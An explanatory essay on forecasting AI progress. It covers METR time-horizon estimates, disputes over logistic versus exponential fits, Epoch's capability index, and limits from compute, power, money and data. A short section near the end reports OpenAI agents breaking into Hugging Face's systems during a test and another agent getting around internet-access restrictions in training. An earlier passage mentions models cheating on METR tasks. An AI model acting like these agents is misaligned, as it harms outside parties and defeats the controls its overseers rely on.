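METR measures a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not by how long the AI system works on it. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is much shorter.

To estimate these horizons, METR times people with relevant expertise on software tasks. If it has no successful human attempt, a researcher estimates the time. By early 2026 there were about 230 tasks, from one second to more than 20 hours long. Each AI model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits this curve to each model's results:

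p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes. This curve is also S-shaped, but it describes one model's success across tasks of different lengths, not growth over time.

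The table shows METR's estimates for some leading models. Most are from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The estimate for o3 is from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
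| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR introduced a new set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. METR (2026) reported that most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, but now estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

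On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalised large values of β. The penalty made every curve too shallow and overstated the horizons of strong models. According to METR, the correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide enough to fit both a doubling time of 89 days and one of seven months. Starting from GPT-5's three hours, doubling every 89 days gives about 12 hours six months later, and doubling every seven months gives about five and a half. Lee therefore warns that the recent acceleration may be a statistical artefact.

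Other measures partly support the acceleration. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found it on three measures in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

### Two models that level off

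*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) uses METR's time horizons for 15 models that had been at the frontier, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had reported that an exponential trend accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It had also tried a logistic curve, and put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted their own logistic curve and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

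That date gives a rough idea of the ceiling, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The newest of the 15 models on that date was o3, with a horizon of around 110 minutes. If the curve passed close to o3, its ceiling was between three and four hours.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for the slowdown. They split a model's ability into two parts and multiplied them:

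h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Base capability, b, comes from the model's size, training data and general training. Reasoning capability, r, comes from training a model to work through problems step by step before answering, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. For models without that training, r is zero. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. Ge and colleagues multiply the parts because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model. If base capability doubles and the bracket triples, the horizon becomes six times as long.

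In their preferred version, base capability (b) and reasoning (r) each follow a logistic curve over time. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, larger models and more data drove the early growth, and reasoning became the main driver just as that growth was fading. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off.

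They prove a more general result for a simplified model that multiplies several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, more slowly as each curve saturates, and hardly at all after the last. Its relative growth rate is the sum of the curves' rates, which can only fall unless a new curve is added, as reasoning was in 2024.

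### Why 27 against 340 is not a fair comparison

Ge and colleagues compared their models by the mean squared error of the predicted horizons. The table adds the square root of that figure, which is a typical error in minutes if the horizons are in minutes.

| Model of growth | Fitted to | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | Horizons | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, both logistic | Results on individual tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
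| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, both flexible curves | Results on individual tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two parts, both exponential | Results on individual tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic curve appears to fit much better than the others, but it is the only one that the researchers fitted by minimising the error measure used in this table. METR minimised errors on a logarithmic scale, which can reverse the ranking. The logistic curve also has one more parameter than the exponential, which makes a close fit easier. And the researchers scored every model on the data they had used to fit it. They acknowledge all of this and say that the comparison is not fair.

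The logistic curve got its low score at the expense of accuracy on earlier models. For example, suppose its ceiling is 220 minutes, its inflection point is on 6 June 2025 and it passes through o1's 40 minutes. It then gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 16 seconds, when METR's estimate was 4 minutes. That error is small in minutes and adds less than 1 to the average of 27, but the curve's value is 15 times too low. Fitting in minutes therefore describes 2024 and 2025 well but gives almost no weight to earlier years.

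### The next models and Alexander's criticism

METR had already measured a model above the curve's ceiling before the paper came out. Cotra, who now works at METR, writes that when she made her forecasts in mid-January, Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. Opus 4.5 was released within weeks of the last model that Ge and colleagues used, so testing the curve on one more model would have shown that the ceiling was too low.

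Opus 4.6 was even further above the logistic ceiling. Its estimated horizon of 12 hours was more than three times the ceiling, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was higher. People who extended the trend did better but were also too cautious. Cotra had calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and had raised her own median forecast to 24 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

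Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among its examples of S-curves announced too early, before the solar projections. Alexander says that the researchers "predicted" the likely course of AI progress and that the next model proved them wrong.

Ge and colleagues had said that they wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to produce a rigorous forecast. They called continued exponential growth plausible and wrote that new breakthroughs could sustain it. But they also made stronger claims, which Alexander could fairly criticise. They wrote in the abstract that the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term, and in the conclusion they described growth as plateauing or possibly linear.

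His criticism does not apply in the same way to the two-part model, which allowed rapid growth until the middle of 2026. Opus 4.6 came out too early to test whether growth would level off after that.

Alexander also argues more broadly that anyone who says AI will never reach a particular dangerous level should explain what model of AI progress they are using, and whether it accounts for things like data centre construction and better algorithms. If they have no such model, he thinks they should base their forecast on the trend's age. Counting from 2019, this gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

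Alexander offers the 22% figure only as a default for people who know nothing about the causes, and the figure depends on the start date. The faster growth since 2024 had lasted about two years when he wrote, so the same rule gives a 50% chance that it ends within another two years.

With the two-part model, Ge and colleagues do try to explain the causes, which partly meets Alexander's demand. But they leave it to people who know more about AI to say whether another advance as important as reasoning is coming. Alexander is similarly unsure, noting that researchers keep finding ways around shortages of training data and asking how long they can continue. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often such advances arrive, which neither side estimates. Someone in 1939 who knew that propellers were near their limit faced a similar problem in judging whether jets would work.

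### Why later measurements do not settle it

A ceiling of three or four hours is now very hard to defend. A much higher ceiling is still possible, because METR's tests could no longer distinguish between the best models. No task in the suite METR used in early 2026 was longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. If a model fails very few tasks, its results show that its horizon is long, but not how long.

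In its March analysis, METR tried several other reasonable methods on Opus 4.6 and found that most gave a lower 50% horizon. In one test, it changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crossed the 50% line at a longer task length.

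A few tasks can also change the estimate a lot. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic, which makes Opus 4.6, told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest tasks were probably included partly because someone overestimated how long they take. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. It considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these choices.

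The next models were even harder to measure. In May, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's June estimate ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. That range would place the model anywhere from slightly behind Opus 4.6 to more than twenty times ahead of it.

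These measurements are too uncertain to distinguish an exponential from a logistic curve with a higher ceiling. Suppose both curves start from GPT-5's three hours in August 2025, with the growth rate k that corresponds to a doubling time of 89 days, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 50 hours. In February 2026 the exponential gives 12.4 hours and the logistic 10.5, both well inside the confidence interval for Opus 4.6. By August 2026 the exponential gives 52 hours and the logistic 26, but both values are beyond the range in which METR trusts its results.

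METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026, announced in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and found some abilities still improving exponentially. This counts against the two-part model's prediction of a general plateau in mid-2026.

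METR also added tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did worse on these. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Critics had long complained that the original tasks left such work out. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objected that a computer could score every task and that none required working with other AI agents. A trend can therefore continue on tasks that a computer can check and still be weak evidence about tasks where people have to judge the answers.

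### What the vertical axis does to the trend

Most AI tests report a percentage, so their scores have to level off at 100%. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* points out that very good and extremely good models both score 100%, while bad and terrible models both score 0%. Each test can compare models only during the short period when their scores are between these limits. Epoch therefore combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no maximum.

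The index has risen roughly in a straight line in recent years, while METR's horizon has grown exponentially. The two results are compatible. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay that criticises both measures, the index has risen about five points with each doubling of METR's 80% horizon.

The table shows an imaginary series of models whose index rises 15 points a year, close to the recent pace. A 15-point rise doubles the horizon three times, so the horizon grows eightfold each year. The two tests are also imaginary, and each score is a logistic function of the index.

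| Year | Index | 80% horizon, hours | Score on easier test | Score on harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 165 | 8 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 180 | 64 | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 195 | 512 | 99.8% | 95% |

The index rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, and the two test scores follow S-curves. Someone who watched only the easier test would report saturation in year 2, though the horizon was still growing eightfold a year. Even if the index stopped at 200, it could gain 50 points from year 0, enough to double the horizon ten times, from one hour to about a thousand.

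Whether a curve has an inflection point also depends on the choice of axis. The curve that Ge and colleagues fitted has an inflection point on 6 June 2025 when plotted in minutes, but none when plotted as the logarithm of minutes, because its slope then falls throughout.

None of these scales is guaranteed to measure equal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth from GPT-4 to o1 fell in this easy range, but the growth after o1 did not.

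Converting one scale to another can also magnify uncertainty. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the earlier pace was 15 points a year and five points still correspond to a doubling of the horizon, the horizon's growth would have increased from 8-fold to 52-fold a year. At the ends of the interval, the new rate would be 23-fold and nearly 340-fold.

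That assessment is evidence against a plateau at Anthropic, but outsiders cannot check most of it, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

Data from everyday work give much shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that AI systems reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes inside Google. Horizons calculated from the index are 33 and 41 times as long. The essay also argues that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extending METR's trend would imply.

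OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The ratio of successes to failures grew by a factor of 2.9 for the shorter tasks and 3.6 for the longer ones. Success rates at only two dates cannot show whether the improvement was speeding up or slowing down.

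## Computing power, electricity, data and money: how far the inputs to AI can grow

METR's chart cannot show whether AI progress has begun to slow, so a forecaster also has to look at what AI companies put into it. They have made most of their progress by training models with more computing power and by finding ways to use that power better. Researchers combine the two as *effective compute*:

effective compute = spending × computing per dollar × share used for one model × algorithmic efficiency

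Algorithmic efficiency is how much a given amount of computing achieves. If it doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half the computing. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it can keep growing after one of the two has stopped growing.

### What looked possible in 2024

When Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* in 2024, the computing used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest training run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 probably needed. Epoch estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow by then.

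| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, as a multiple of the run on trend |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 0.05 to 1.5 |
| Electricity at several linked sites | 0.1 to 10 |
| Chips | 0.5 to 25 |
| Training data | 0.3 to 1,000 |
| Processing delays | 15 to 500 |

Processing delays limit training because computers work through the data in batches, and each batch has to wait for the one before. Larger models take longer to process each batch, so fewer batches fit into nine months, the longest training run Epoch considered.

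Epoch's electricity estimate started from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on a cluster that could draw 27 megawatts. If the trend continued, a training run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. Epoch expected American data centres to have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030, of which one company might be able to use 8 gigawatts for a single run.

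Epoch concluded that the trend could probably continue to 2030, and that electricity would run short first, followed by chips. It left open whether investors would pay. The ranges in the table are wide, but at fourfold yearly growth, a hundredfold difference in a limit changes the date it is reached by only 3.3 years. Even at the low end of the range for linked sites, electricity would stop the trend only about 20 months before 2030.

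As far as outsiders can tell, the trend has continued. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. That is 25 times the figure for GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, so the computation used grew about fourfold a year. But companies have published little about newer runs. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the data since 2024 scarce and uncertain.

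### Money

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The first four planned to raise their capital spending, which pays for buildings and equipment, from about $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026, an increase of 77%. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent over $210 billion from July to September, 84% more than a year earlier, and that in October they expected to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, in line with the plan.

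World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would reach a tenth of that in just under five years, or nearly five and a half if world output grew by 5% a year. Spending could not grow at that rate for much longer, because all investment makes up only about a quarter of world output.

Some of this money is for Amazon's warehouses and for computers that serve ordinary cloud customers, so Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) overstates AI spending when it describes the whole total as AI-related. The companies don't give the AI share in their published plans, but it hardly affects when AI spending would reach a tenth of world output. If the share were three-quarters, that would happen only about six months later than if all the money were for AI.

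This calculation gives an upper limit, like Moore's comparison of chip revenue with the world economy. Investors may stop the growth much sooner. Google, Meta and Amazon all spent more in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses brought in. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion. When the four companies reported their results, they lost about $900 billion in market value in a day. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that growth is also slowing in the advertising and retail businesses that pay for much of the spending.

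The companies can reply that customers are buying what they build. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew by 48%. But even in optimistic forecasts, spending growth slows. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the large cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. That is at most 60% more than in 2026 and would leave them about $163 billion short of cash.

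### Chips and electricity

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Spending has been growing by a factor of 1.77 a year, and Epoch's 2024 study found that computing per dollar doubled every two years, or grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. Together, these two rates would increase the computing power bought by a factor of 2.5 a year, which is about the observed rate.

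The growth was about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI found some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

If chip supply grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would still be ahead of what the 2024 study required. That study estimated that, if the trend continued, a training run in 2030 would need chips equivalent to almost 20 million of Nvidia's H100s. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts total sales by about the end of 2025 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. At that growth rate, the total would pass 100 million in early 2028.

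The leading AI companies have expanded faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If companies with a quarter of the total expanded fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would have all of it in about three years. After that, they could grow only 2.5-fold a year, so their computing power would double every nine months instead of every six. Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that chip production would have to grow faster to prevent this slowdown, and that this would require "dramatic economic changes" because AI investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

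A lack of electricity has already delayed some projects. The investor Tunguz quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying in October 2025 that he might have chips in stock that he could not plug in, because no building was ready for them. A year later, Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity. New power lines in the United States typically take about ten years, and in 2024 new power stations were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection.

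Yet the amount of power needed still looks attainable. Epoch AI now expects the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4–16 GW, a range that includes its earlier estimate of 6 GW. One of the largest AI data centres, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has a capacity of about 1.1 GW. If the largest site's capacity doubled every year, it would reach 6 GW in about two and a half years. Companies can also link several sites or build their own gas-fired power stations. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the infrastructure to power a 2030 training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips, so companies that can buy the chips could afford it too.

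### Data and algorithms

Training data looked like a nearer limit in 2024 than it does now. The largest known training sets contained about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the public web contained about 500 trillion, roughly 30 times as much. Developers usually enlarge a model in step with its data, so training on all of that text would have meant a model 30 times as large and 900 times as much computing. If computing grew fourfold a year, developers would have used up the text in about five years. Images, video and text written by AI systems could extend the supply.

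Companies have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires many tasks whose answers a computer can check, so web text matters less. Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could help create more of these tasks, but found hardly any estimates of what companies spend on data. Training data may remain scarce for skills such as research judgement, because the results are hard to check.

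Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that found it grew by factors of 3, 3.5 and 10 a year. Another study found that efficiency in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, grew by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. If that is right, some algorithmic gains appear only when companies also use more computing power, so a shortage of chips would slow growth in both efficiency and computing power.

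### Whether further progress will cost too much

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the most important trend in AI, the rapid growth in computing used for pre-training, has already ended. He writes that since late 2024 companies have relied instead on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason for longer before they answer. By his analysis, most of the recent gains in reasoning came from letting models think for longer.

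The cost of training a model is spread over everyone who uses it, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every task. Ord also finds that reinforcement learning gives much smaller gains than pre-training did for the same increase in computing. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises another essay in which he argues that the cost of using AI agents may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

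If, for example, the cost of a task tripled whenever its length doubled, then after five doublings tasks would be 32 times as long but cost 243 times as much, so each hour of work would cost 7.6 times as much. Eventually it would be cheaper to employ a person. AI could then stop improving in practice even though longer tasks were still technically possible, much as airlines stopped buying faster aircraft. Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, so the rapid progress of 2026 does not contradict his forecast.

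The best reply to Ord's argument is that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level, as Epoch AI estimates. Even a ninefold fall would more than cancel the increase in this example within a year. Hardware is also getting better at running agents. The world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its general computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Ord's argument therefore depends on companies moving to harder tasks faster than the cost of existing ones falls.

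In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes developers' complaints about usage limits. But prices may rise while capacity is short, and current demand doesn't show how many customers would pay ten times as much.

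### AI systems doing AI research

AI progress could speed up even if the supply of chips and money grows more slowly, because AI systems increasingly help to improve their successors. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems speed up the research that produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power.

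Their answer depends on three quantities. They estimate that 1% more research effort eventually leads to 1% better algorithmic efficiency, because both had been growing about threefold a year. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hardly anyone has measured the third quantity, which is how much one extra point on the index increases research productivity. If one point increases it by more than about 15%, each round of improvement leads to a larger one and the acceleration sustains itself.

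They then roughly estimate that last figure. Anthropic's engineers said that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The index had risen by about 16 points since February 2025, when AI's effect on their productivity was unclear and possibly zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. The engineers would have had to become about eleven times as productive to reach it, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably too high.

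A loop of this strength still makes progress faster than it would be without AI's help. At 9% per point, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.6%, then about 0.3%, and so on, for a total of roughly 2.4%. However, progress continues to depend on people adding researchers and chips.

The main objection is that 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. Cunningham and colleagues accept this and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. They cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of cases, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI said the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up since October 2025 also supports the objection.

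However, OpenAI's increase could also mean the threshold is higher. If research effort now grew fivefold a year while efficiency still grew only threefold, the same effort would produce less, and each index point would have to raise productivity by about 23% for the loop to sustain itself.

Research also includes steps that AI cannot yet speed up. Suppose two stages of training each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total computing falls only to 50.5% of the original amount, so the whole process is just under twice as efficient. Testing ideas also takes a lot of computing. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly train a released model. A thousand AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results.

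### Slower growth does not mean a ceiling

The table uses estimates from Cunningham and colleagues to show roughly what slower growth in computing would do. They find that the Epoch index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.718). The table also assumes that algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year and that METR's 80% time horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the index.

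| Training compute grows each year by a factor of | Effective compute grows by a factor of | Index points gained per year | Months for the 80% horizon to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 13 | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 1 (no growth) | 3 | 7 | 8.4 |

The top row is close to the recent pace of about 15 points a year. The match may be partly luck, since a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would have given 24 points. In the second row, the leading companies can expand only as fast as the chip supply grows. In the third, spending grows only as fast as the world economy, while chips continue to improve.

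Capability keeps rising in every row. If spending grew no faster than the economy, the horizon would take about six months to double instead of less than four. That would be a large slowdown, but not evidence of a ceiling. A forecaster who saw the index's yearly gain fall from 16 points to 10 and fitted an S-curve might wrongly predict a limit.

The bottom row is the least reliable, because better algorithms may be useful only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which this is true. In that case, capability reaches a ceiling once computing power stops growing, but not if its growth only slows.

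### Stopping by choice

Companies can also stop a trend deliberately. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. In September another of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models worked with software tools. It also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. No shortage of chips, electricity, data or money caused these decisions.

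The pauses seem to have been short. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a 17 November report on tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. That was less than two months after the second pause began, though OpenAI may have done much of the model's training earlier. If a company pauses for two months and then continues at its previous rate, it reaches every later level two months late. It may even catch up, because chip makers keep producing during the pause. Rivals can also continue, so a pause by one company slows the whole field less than a pause by all of them.

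Governments and local residents could cause a longer delay. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, less than an eighth of what the four largest companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. A legal limit on the size of training runs would be more serious, because it would cap one input for as long as it lasted. Better algorithms could still raise capability.

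A forecaster could not predict such a decision by plotting past growth. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a follow-up to its earlier study, concluded that all the main inputs could keep growing until 2030. It listed tighter regulation and a loss of investor confidence among the most credible reasons they might not.
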